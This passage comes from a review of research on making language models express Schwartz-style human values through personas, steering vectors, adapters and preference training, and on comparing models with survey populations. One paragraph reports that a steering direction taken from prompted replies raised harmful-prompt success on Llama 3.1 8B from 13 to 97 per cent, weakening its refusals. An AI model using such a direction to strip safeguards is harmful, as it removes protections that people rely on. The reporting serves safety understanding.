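Value personas can be built only for countries that have already been surveyed, because they require individual people's answers to the ten questions. The correction also requires people's answers to other questions. A researcher with the WVS records for Ghana already has Ghanaians' real answers to hundreds of questions, so the method is useful mainly for questions the survey left out. The personas also reflect people's values at the time of the survey, not today.

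Because a few personas produce much of the gain, a short new survey with a small sample might be enough for a country without recent data, though the results would depend more on who happened to take part. A developer with no data could borrow respondents from a neighbouring country, which is a reasonable guess given Wang's result. None of these studies tested either approach.

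## Prompting a persona with a dominant Schwartz value

Building personas from real respondents requires survey records, but a much shorter prompt can describe someone who prizes one of Schwartz's values and leave the model to infer how that person feels about the others. Across a set of such personas, the values correlate in the same circular pattern as people's values do. But that pattern is much the same in most countries, so reproducing it doesn't show that the personas share any one country's priorities.

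### Which prompts bring out the circle

Rozen and colleagues asked whether the answers a model gives in one conversation fit together as a single person's do. Someone who wants power over others, for instance, is unlikely to put as much weight on caring for them. The team gave the 57-item PVQ to six models from 2023 and 2024, 300 times with each of five prompts:

- the questionnaire alone
- a title and surname
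- an age, gender, occupation and hobby, chosen at random
- a biography of two or three sentences, written by the model
- a dominant value, in a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws"

The value phrases came from a different questionnaire than the one the persona answered, so they didn't repeat its items. The table shows the misfit between each model's map of the 19 values and the map for Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups, at a temperature of 0.7. A misfit of 0 is a perfect match, and spacing the values evenly around a circle in random order gives about 0.92 on average.

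| Model | Questionnaire alone | Name | Job and hobby | Biography | Dominant value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

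When given only the questionnaire, GPT-4 did barely better than chance. Models without a persona tended either to give nearly the same answers in every run or to answer inconsistently on items about the same value. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first, which people rank 16th, and caring for close others 18th, which people rank first.

The dominant-value prompt worked best overall and was the only one that worked well for every model. A prompt with a job and hobby did slightly better with Gemma 2 27B, and one with a biography did equally well with GPT-4. The dominant-value prompt gave similar results when the two Llama models answered the questions one at a time instead of all together.

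### Why naming one value is enough

Rozen and colleagues found that a persona's scores fall steadily with distance from the named value on Schwartz's circle. A persona told to value obeying rules also rates tradition and security highly, and rates stimulation low. For five of the six models, the average scores followed a sine curve around the circle.

A curve of this shape produces the circle by itself. Suppose each value has a position on the circle, given as an angle *φ*, and the prompt names the value at angle *θ*. The persona's score for the value at *φ* is then

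score = *m* + *b* cos(*φ* − *θ*),

where *m* is the average score and *b* is how strongly the prompt affects the answers. If the prompts name every value equally often, the correlation between two values across all the personas is exactly cos(*φ*₁ − *φ*₂). For neighbours among 19 evenly spaced values, that is 0.95. It is 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

The model therefore only has to judge correctly how similar each value is to the one in the prompt. This takes some knowledge of what values have in common, because the prompt mentions only one. But the resulting correlations are much stronger than those among people, who often combine values that the theory treats as opposed.

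### Scoring a simulated population

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the method to newer models and to reported behaviour. Their prompts both name and define the value. The one for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", then mentions social status, prestige, and control over people and resources. They wrote one prompt for each of the ten values and repeated each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They asked more than five million questions across seven open models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and Qwen3-235B.

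The personas first responded to yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, 50 for each trait. Personas from opposite ends of Schwartz's two axes tended to agree with different statements. Those that valued conservation or self-enhancement agreed more with conservative political views than other personas did, which matches research on people. When the prompt named the value without defining it, the expected pattern appeared only partly, so the definition contributes a good deal to the pattern.

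The main test used the 40-item PVQ. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to map the correlations between the ten values, then Procrustes analysis to shift, rotate and resize the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The structure score is 1 minus the remaining misfit, which ranges from 0 to 1.

These scores measure how well two maps fit, though Yehudai and colleagues label them as correlations in their results. If the human map were ten values evenly spaced around a circle, a simulated map with two neighbours swapped would score 0.93, and one with three separate pairs swapped would score 0.78. A circle squashed to half its height would score 0.90, and a random order would score about 0.17 on average.

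### Mixing ten personas into a population

The score depends on how many simulated respondents hold each dominant value. The simplest choice is 10 per cent for each. For more realistic proportions, Yehudai and colleagues drew on *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), which sorts ESS respondents into types. Each type has an ideal ranking of the values, derived from Schwartz's circle of values. The stimulation type, for example, puts stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. Respondents belong to the type whose ranking best matches their answers, if the correlation is at least 0.5.

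According to Yehudai and colleagues, up to 53 per cent of people fit no type. The team tried three ways of representing these people, as well as a mix that gave more weight to the prompts whose answers best matched the human correlations. The table shows each method's average structure score over the seven models, and the share of the population that would get the benevolence prompt if a hypothetical 10 per cent of people were of that type.

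| Mix | Benevolence prompt | No value prompt | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10% | 0% | 0.794 |
| Human shares, leaving out people of no type | 21.3% | 0% | 0.809 |
| Human shares, people of no type spread over all ten | 15.3% | 0% | 0.818 |
| Human shares, unprompted model for people of no type | 10% | 53% | 0.828 |
| Weighted by each prompt's fit | varies | 0% | 0.788 |

Using the unprompted model for people of no type gave the best score for six of the seven models. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model is the most effective way to simulate people without a dominant value, but the evidence for this is thin. "No type" includes people who have a favourite value, such as someone who puts stimulation first and tradition second, a combination that the circle makes unlikely. People of no type also differ from one another, while an unprompted model tends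 to repeat its answers.

If the unprompted answers were all identical and equal to the average of the prompted ones, adding them would shrink every variance and covariance in the same proportion and leave the correlations unchanged. The gain from 0.809 to 0.828 must therefore come from differences between the model's default answers and that average. Those differences could explain the better map even if the default resembled nobody in the untyped group.

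The choice of mix also mattered less than the choice of model. Average scores ranged from 0.788 to 0.828 across mixes, but from 0.745 to 0.867 across models. Model size didn't predict the score, since Mixtral, an older model, scored highest and GPT-OSS 20B lowest.

### Values and reported behaviour

A persona that prioritises benevolence should also say that it helps people. To test such links, the researchers gave the personas five more questionnaires and correlated each of the ten values with each behaviour. For donations, for example, ten values and nine kinds of charity give 90 correlations. They then correlated these results with the corresponding results from studies of people. The table gives these final correlations averaged over the seven models, first for the equal mix and then for the mix with unprompted models.

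| Questionnaire | What the persona reports | Human comparison | Equal mix | With unprompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether it would keep 15 shekels or give them up for a partner and a good cause | 46 Israeli business students | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often it did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Big Five | Personality, in 60 items | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 | 0.64 |
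| Donations | How likely it is to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prosocialness | How often it helps, shares and comforts, in 16 items | 585 young Italians | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The mix that gave the best map was therefore slightly worse than equal shares at matching behaviour. Qwen3-235B had the highest average over the five tests, at 0.68 with unprompted models included, and Llama 3 8B had the lowest, at 0.46. On prosocialness, Llama 3 8B had almost no relation to the human pattern (−0.04).

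Yehudai and colleagues mark nearly all these results as statistically significant, but their test resamples only the models' answers. This leaves out uncertainty in the human figures, which is large for the charity game. With 46 students, a measured correlation of 0.3 between a value and giving is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.01 to 0.54.

Some of the agreement also follows from the wording of the prompts. The universalism prompt mentions protecting the environment and the tradition prompt mentions religion and being devout, while the donation questionnaire covers both environmental organisations and religious causes. The benevolence prompt describes a helpful person, and the prosocialness scale has items on helping. The results for donations and prosocialness were still the weakest, so this overlap did not guarantee a good match. The higher scores for everyday behaviour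 are harder to attribute to a few shared words because its 85 items are varied.

Neither the structure score nor the behaviour score penalises exaggeration much. Resizing the map removes most information about how strong the correlations are, and a model whose links between values and behaviour were all three times as strong as people's would get a perfect behaviour score. Suchecki and Florès did find such exaggeration when they gave models real respondents' values. The models also answered the value and behaviour questionnaires separately, so a persona's two sets of answers had only the prompt in common. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between ten kinds of persona and show little about how individuals of the same kind differ.

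The team also tried conveying the value by showing the model a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in. The average behaviour score was 0.42 with the completed questionnaire alone, compared with 0.59 with the ordinary prompt. GPT-OSS 120B did slightly better with the questionnaire (0.68 against 0.66), but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Most models thus followed a plain description of the value more closely than a set of answers reflecting it, as Abels and colleagues also found with WVS answers.

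### Raising a value in conversation

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, devised a score for whether a value prompt changes what a persona says in ordinary conversation, which questionnaires don't show. They took 1,000 short dialogues and had a 13-billion-parameter model, Wizard-Vicuna, write the next reply to each, once for every value. One prompt asked only for a short response. The other named the value and asked for a response that "aligns with the value". A separate classifier then judged whether the value was present before and after the reply.

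A reply earns 1 point if the value appears for the first time or remains present, loses 1 point if the value disappears, and loses half a point if the value stays absent. The total is rescaled to run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

For self-direction, 310 dialogues expressed the value at the start and 690 did not. With the plain prompt, the value appeared in 175 dialogues, remained in 192, disappeared from 118 and stayed absent from 515. The total is 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5, or −8.5. The worst possible total is −310 − 345, or −655, and the best is 1,000, so the score is

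(−8.5 + 655) / (1,000 + 655) ≈ 0.39.

Naming the value raised this to 0.85, the largest gain among the ten values. Conformity gained least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The average over all ten rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

The prompt clearly changed the replies, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the classifier makes many mistakes. On test sentences that supported, opposed or were unrelated to self-direction, it chose the right label only 52 per cent of the time. A persona also scores higher if it expresses its value in every reply, which few people do. The score measures only the named value, so it can't show whether the persona expresses opposing values less, as Schwartz's circular model predicts.

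The items in *Value Portrait* (2025) could help test this. They are based on real conversations with chatbots, and when an item is strongly linked to two values in the same direction, those values tend to be close together on Schwartz's circle.

Expressing a whole profile in conversation may be harder than expressing one value. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents with value profiles from the WVS discussed topics such as labour and education with each other. In nearly half of cases, they failed from the outset to show their assigned profiles.

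### How much comes from the meaning of the words

Schwartz's circle of values can emerge from the questionnaire without any respondents. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted each of the 57 PVQ items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The embeddings were all similar because the items share the same phrasing, so the team subtracted the average embedding from each. They then correlated the items as if the numbers were people's answers.

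The values formed a recognisable circle. Across all 171 pairs of values, the correlations between embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those from people, accounting for 55 per cent of the variance. After rotation, the two maps agreed at 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, where 1 is a perfect match. This agreement corresponds to a structure score of roughly 0.7.

Rozen and colleagues' dominant-value personas scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on the same questionnaire, with the same human benchmark. They did better than the wording alone, though only slightly in the weakest cases, and many personas with only a name or a job did worse. The meaning of the items probably explains much of the circular pattern of values in the personas' answers, and perhaps some of it in people's answers too, since anyone who understands the questions can see which ones are similar.

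The models' training data may also have covered Schwartz's theory, including his circle of values. The questionnaires are public, and Yehudai and colleagues took their definitions from Schwartz's work. A circle in the personas' answers would be stronger evidence if the questions were unfamiliar to the models.

Value prompts also make a model's writing more uniform. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared replies to the same dilemmas with and without an instruction to prioritise a value, and found that the instructed replies varied less in vocabulary and meaning. The network units specific to prompted values responded mainly to definitions and keywords, such as "threat" for security. Units specific to unprompted expression responded to a wider range of situations, such as someone overcoming a setback.

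Asking the model to reason about its values can make this worse. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare and inferred the simulated users' values from what they wrote and did. These values varied 7 per cent more than the real users' values at the lowest reasoning setting, but 41 per cent less at the highest. At the highest setting, the averages also moved towards the extremes.

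### What would show a match with a country

The equal mix contains as many personas devoted to power as to benevolence. This is unrealistic, since most societies rank benevolence far above power, but the population still had a structure score of 0.79. Raising every persona's tradition rating by one point would make the population much more traditional without changing any correlation.

Models can also match the human correlations and still rank values differently from people. In Rozen and colleagues' data at a temperature of 0, the dominant-value personas of GPT-4, Gemini and both Llama models ranked tolerance first on average, while people ranked it sixth. All six models rated dominance over others even lower than people do. These comparisons use an international average for people, and the human samples for the behaviour tests came from a few mostly Western countries. Neither study gave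 its personas a nationality.

Witte and colleagues compare countries by how common each value type is, which suggests a suitable test. A researcher could calculate the share of each type among half of the Polish respondents in the ESS and mix the prompted personas in those proportions. The researcher would then subtract the average for all countries, so that personas get no credit for reproducing the ranking most societies share, and check whether the personas' centred averages match those of the other half. The spread of answers and the strength of the correlations should match as well.

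The test also needs a control. Personas mixed in Polish proportions should resemble Poles more than personas mixed in Portuguese proportions do. This should also hold on questions outside the PVQ, such as trust or immigration, because the PVQ answers determine the mix. Ten prompts may be too few to pass this test, since every persona of one type gets the same description. A developer could instead give each persona a full profile of all ten values, either in the prompt or by changing the model.

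## Changing the model itself to express a value profile

Instead of relying on a prompt, developers can change the model itself, either temporarily while it generates text or permanently through further training. Most work of this kind has raised or lowered one value at a time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, started from the complete value profiles of real people and had a model advise each of them on dilemmas. The model had to recommend what fit the person's priorities, not play that person.

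### Steering vectors, adapters and preference training

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers (3,584 in one widely used small model), and each layer adjusts the list before passing it on. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations.

Activation steering changes the states directly. Suppose each state were a list of only two numbers. Across many replies that express power, the average state at some layer is (2.0, 1.0), and across replies that don't, it is (1.5, 1.4). The difference, (0.5, −0.4), is a steering vector for power. While the model writes a new reply, the software multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the state at every token. At a strength of 2, a state of (1.0, 1.0) becomes (2.0, 0.2). Greater strength usually makes the value more prominent but can make the text less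 coherent. The developer can switch the vector off at any time, because the network's weights stay the same.

An adapter does change the weights, which are the numbers by which the network multiplies its states. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original table of weights, *W*, and trains a small correction to it:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. A developer can therefore train a separate adapter for each value and load the ones a user needs.

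Training an adapter takes examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a question with one target answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In preference training, each example is a question with a preferred reply and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), tries to increase

log(*p*₁ / *p*₁ before training) − log(*p*₂ / *p*₂ before training),

where *p*₁ is the probability of the preferred reply and *p*₂ that of the rejected one. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the result is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. To train an adapter for power, the developer prefers replies that express power over replies that don't.

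### Choosing the values that a question raises

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who completed the 57-item PVQ. They centred each person's scores for the 19 values, so a positive score is above that person's average.

Few questions involve all 19 values. A second language model therefore acts as a classifier and gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question at hand. The software then calculates

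*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ,

where *u*ᵥ is the user's centred score for value *v* and *r*ᵥ is its relevance. The two values with the highest *s*ᵥ become the targets.

In one of the paper's dilemmas, a person must decide whether to take a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. They would have complete independence, but their sister needs help with newborn twins, and three elderly neighbours rely on them for medicine deliveries. The user in the example strongly prioritizes achievement, self-direction and control of resources. The figures below are invented to fit that description.

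| Value | User's score, *u*ᵥ | Relevance, *r*ᵥ | *s*ᵥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 1 | +1.40 |
| Power over resources | +1.3 | 0.5 | +0.65 |
| Self-direction in action | +1.2 | 1 | +1.20 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | +0.70 |
| Caring | +0.1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Tradition | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Achievement and self-direction become the targets. Power over resources ranks second in the user's profile but drops to fourth because it is only partly relevant to the dilemma. The prompt names and defines the two targets and lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities, here only societal security. In the paper's example, the model recommended staying at home when it had no information about the user's values, and taking the residency when it had some.

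The formula can rank an irrelevant value above a relevant one. For example, tradition is irrelevant to the dilemma, but its score of 0 is higher than the score for societal security, which is relevant. If a user had fewer than two relevant values above their own average, the formula, applied literally, would select an irrelevant one.

The researchers conveyed the targets through the prompt, by adding two steering vectors in the middle and later layers, or by loading adapters trained with DPO. They stopped at two values because additional vectors tended to weaken one another and could make the text less coherent.

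### How well the advice matched the profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 dilemmas covering 132 pairs of values from different ends of Schwartz's axes. Each dilemma came with two short replies, one for each value. They drew the training examples from about five sixths of the dilemmas. The final test used 132 other dilemmas and 152 of the 959 profiles. For each value that could rank first, they picked eight profiles, and they chose the profiles to differ as much as possible.

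GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. A second automatic judge scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column shows results from a less carefully tuned repeat on Qwen3-8B.

| What the model received | Rank correlation, Llama | Reasoning, Llama | Rank correlation, Qwen |
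|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Demographic details | 0.13 | 3.95 | 0.08 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Selected values and steering vectors | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 |

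Age, gender, ethnicity and party made almost no difference. Selecting values worked better than describing the whole profile, including for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 against 0.21). Adding the adapters to the prompt raised Llama's correlation by 0.15 but Qwen's by only 0.05, so for Qwen a good prompt alone produced most of the gain.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage over the full profile to focusing on the values that matter for the question. But when they removed the list of lower-priority values from the prompt, Llama's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. To keep the advantage on Llama, the prompt therefore had to include the relevant lower-priority values as well as the two most relevant priorities.

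The choice of profiles probably made the unpersonalised model look worse than it would with ordinary users. People whose first priority is dominance over others are rare, but they made up as large a share of the test as people who put caring first. Without personalisation, the correlation was −0.04 for the dominance group and 0.20 for the caring group. A representative sample would contain more people whose values already resemble the model's default.

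Dilemmas of this kind are also uncommon in everyday use. In a sample of 10,000 real opening requests to a chatbot, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved conflicting values.

### Weaker reasoning and reluctant values

The automatic judge's reasoning score fell from 4.00 to 3.41 with selected values and adapters, and to 3.16 when steering vectors replaced the adapters. Some of this loss is visible in the replies. In the residency example, one steered reply got the dilemma backwards, warning that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, and then recommended the residency anyway.

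Human raters saw a smaller loss than the automatic judge did. In 549 ratings by 52 people, the average fell from 4.10 for the unpersonalised model to 3.88 with selected values and adapters, while the judge's average fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The researchers suspect that the judge gives lower scores to recommendations that seem selfish. But the human ratings are a weak standard too, because people who rated the same reply hardly agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

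In another study, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised the ratings of those values slightly, by 0.19 on a six-point scale (from 4.44 to 4.62, with all figures rounded), and left the ratings of other values almost unchanged. Nobody tested whether people also notice the larger gains from adapters, so the figure of 0.52 depends on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings.

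Power, achievement and personal security were the hardest priorities to match. With selected values and adapters, the correlation was 0.41 for users who put dominance first and 0.43 for those who put achievement first, compared with 0.61 for those who put protecting nature first. The reasons may differ, since the dominance group's correlation started at −0.04 and rose more than the nature group's, while the achievement group's started at 0.11 and rose less. Putting the full profile in the prompt was nearly useless for the dominance group, with a correlation of 0.04.

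Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's cautious and prosocial defaults resist these values. The training examples may also contribute. Both sides of every dilemma had to be comparably defensible, so the replies expressing dominance were probably mild.

### Where a model represents values

Steering works only if the model's internal states differ systematically between replies that express a value and replies that don't. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for this difference in single neurons, the units inside each layer. They told a model to immerse itself in a value or in its opposite, then had it answer everyday dilemmas. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if the share of prompts that activated it differed by at least three percentage points between the two conditions.

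In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at most 57 of the 14,336 neurons (under 0.4 per cent) met this criterion. Most were around the 15th of the model's 32 layers. Amplifying the neurons for a value and suppressing those for its opposite made replies express the value more strongly, while editing the same number of random neurons had no substantial effect. This is good evidence that the neurons influence how values appear in the text, but it doesn't show that so few neurons hold a model's values, because a lower threshold would have included more.

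Su and colleagues worked only with the four ends of Schwartz's axes. After editing, self-enhancement had the lowest or joint-lowest score in all four models. That fits the difficulty with power and achievement, though the models may also have scored lower on self-enhancement before editing.

A prompt and a model's own tendencies might lead it to express the same value through different mechanisms. To test this, Han and colleagues extracted two steering vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values from replies to real users' questions. They calculated each vector by taking the model's average internal state in replies that expressed the value and subtracting the average in replies that didn't. The "intrinsic" vector used replies the model gave without any instruction about values, while the "prompted" vector used replies it gave when instructed to prioritise the value.

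The two vectors partly overlap. The table shows how much each raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the steered value, averaged over the ten values and five languages. The last two rows use only the part of each vector that the other doesn't share.

| Vector | Multiple-choice PVQ (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored 0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
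| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Prompted vectors were clearly stronger on the multiple-choice questionnaire but barely stronger when the model answered in its own words. Vectors extracted from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than English vocabulary.

The directions common to both vectors form a rough version of Schwartz's circle, with related values close together, but the parts that differ do not. This suggests that the shared directions encode most of a value's meaning. It is weaker evidence of a human-like value system, because Pellert and colleagues found that the wording of the PVQ produces much of the circle by itself.

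Much of what is unique to the prompted vectors has little to do with values. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors points in a similar direction across the ten values, and Han and colleagues found that this common direction makes the model more obedient. When they added it to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 13 to 97 per cent on one standard set of requests. This is probably because the team built the prompted vectors from replies to an instruction to prioritise a value, and the replies that express the value are also the ones that followed the instruction.

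A developer who derives steering vectors from prompted replies could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's vectors carry less of this risk because they came from contrasting pieces of advice, without an instruction to hold the value. The partial overlap may also explain why combining a prompt with steering vectors worked better on Llama than either alone.

### Training on survey ratings

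Pairs of contrasting replies take effort to write and check. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried training data that is easier to produce, in which each example is a statement about a value and a rating from 1 to 6. They wrote 594 statements covering Schwartz's ten values and combined them with question templates to make 16,000 examples.

To lower a value such as security, the researchers recorded the model's own rating of every statement. They changed the ratings of all security statements to 1, left the rest as they were, and trained an adapter on the result by supervised fine-tuning. They also trained a control adapter the same way on the unchanged ratings, so that they could separate the effect of the new ratings from the effect of training on questionnaires in general.

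The three models' ratings of the targeted value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average on statements left out of training. Their ratings of the other nine values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The harder test was whether the change reached beyond questionnaires. Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has only recently got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to blame the poster. The researchers measured this with

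gain = change in P(low) − change in P(high) + ½ × change in P(other),

where P(low) is the probability of the verdict that someone with little regard for the value would give, P(high) is that of the opposite verdict, and P(other) is that of the remaining one. Suppose the probability that the poster was wrong rises from 0.30 to 0.38, that of the opposite verdict falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and that of a neutral verdict rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The gain is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.01, or 19 per cent. The measure thus counts a direct shift between opposite verdicts twice.

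Average gains were 5.08 per cent for Falcon3 7B, 10.58 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.50 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Even the largest gain corresponds to a shift of only about nine percentage points of probability, if the whole shift was from one verdict to its opposite. The models became more likely to give the expected verdict, but most individual verdicts may have stayed the same.

Raising a value by changing its ratings to 6 had much weaker effects, probably because the models already rated most values highly. This matters because matching a real profile requires raising some values and lowering others.

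Conformity did not transfer in any model, even though its questionnaire ratings fell. Nie and colleagues traced this to the wording of the statements. Three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", whereas statements on most other values more often described actions. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the average gain became positive in all three models. Rewriting statements on self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the language of restraint reduced the gains. Qwen's gain on universalism fell from 14.55 to −11.76, so the adapter now pushed its verdicts the wrong way. Statements meant to measure the same value can therefore train different behaviour depending on their wording.

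Lowering the achievement value reduced all three models' scores in text-based adventure games, which reward players for reaching goals. Lowering the power value had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements described legitimate authority and wealth, while the games recorded harmful ways of gaining power.

In the Reddit test, DPO and activation steering did much worse than training on ratings, with average results ranging from a 3.59 per cent loss to a 1.18 per cent gain. Both methods had worked for personal advice, and the difference is probably due to the training examples. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on advice about dilemmas and tested on similar dilemmas, whereas Nie and colleagues built their contrasts from short statements about values and tested on moral verdicts. Neither study shows that one method is better for every purpose.

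### When a prompt is enough

Training a model takes more resources than writing a prompt, so a developer would like to know in advance which values require training. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict this. They assigned 242 WVS questions to Schwartz's ten values, marked whether each answer counts for or against a value, and used this scheme to score 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents.

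The team then looked for the least demanding method that worked for each value in two small models: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or renewed pre-training. A method counted as working if it moved the model's score by about as much as two countries typically differ. Prompts were enough for most values, but power and tradition appeared to need at least fine-tuning.

These predictions agreed with results on a separate dataset in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 per cent. Always recommending a prompt would have done better, at 85 per cent, because a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20. In the paper's own demonstration, a prompt raised one model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, although the method had recommended fine-tuning for that value.

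The scoring scheme is also doubtful. It ranks power as the second most important value among survey respondents worldwide, whereas power ranked last in Schwartz and Bardi's samples. Scores built from WVS questions may therefore not measure the same thing as Schwartz's questionnaires. The sixth wave of the WVS could be used to check this, since its respondents answered both kinds of question.

### What researchers have tried on countries

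None of these studies used steering vectors, edited neurons or adapters to give a model a country's profile of Schwartz values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used profiles of individual Americans, and Zhang and colleagues used national differences only as a standard of comparison. Others have trained models on survey answers from several countries, much as OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit posts, but they aimed to match people's answers to particular questions.

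Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on WVS answers from 12 countries. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and position on the two axes of the cultural map. On six questions excluded from training, a 70-billion-parameter model gave the respondent's exact answer 49.7 per cent of the time before DPO on the survey data and 57.9 per cent afterwards. Its response distributions also came closer to people's.

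However, the answers became more uniform, with their standard deviation falling from 64 to 50 per cent of the human figure. For Nigeria it was only 11 per cent, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for the Western countries in the test. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, so a method can score well on accuracy by ignoring disagreement within each country. Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a reward for matching the human distribution, but its answers became even less varied, at 21 per cent of the human spread.

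Correcting a model for one country can also leave another as its worst match. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models with WVS data for 63 demographic personas from the United States, Poland and China, then trained adapters on the five personas each model matched worst. The Polish model Bielik improved on all five, and its average error on them fell by 16.8 per cent, but its worst matches shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people.

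## Differences between people within a country

Bielik's worst matches were older people from one country. A single national profile hides such differences within a country. Researchers can use surveys that record education, income, religion and age to see whose answers are furthest from a model's, and whether adding those details to a persona brings its answers closer to those of the people it represents.

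### Whose answers a model gives by default

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the European Social Survey (ESS) in 2023 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral and were given no persona. Each model answered each of 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times in English, and the researchers used its most common answer to each question. They left out questions that at least one model refused every time.

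For each person and question, the alignment score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options.

If a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A person's overall score is the average over all questions.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but the measure favours models that avoid the ends of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, often chose the middle. Wightman and colleagues therefore compared each model's score for a group with its average score for everyone, then averaged these differences over the ten models.

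| Groups compared (higher score first) | Difference in alignment |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a five-option question, Swedes and Bulgarians differed by a little under half a step, and income groups by about a fifth of a step. These differences were small for any one answer, but they followed a consistent social pattern. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates, and were higher for people in white-collar jobs. They were lower for unemployed people, more religious people and those who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority.

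The choice of questions probably explains part of the religious gap. Several are about gender equality and gay rights, and most of the models either supported equality or refused to answer them. A survey with more questions about helping neighbours might show a smaller gap.

### How much the country explains

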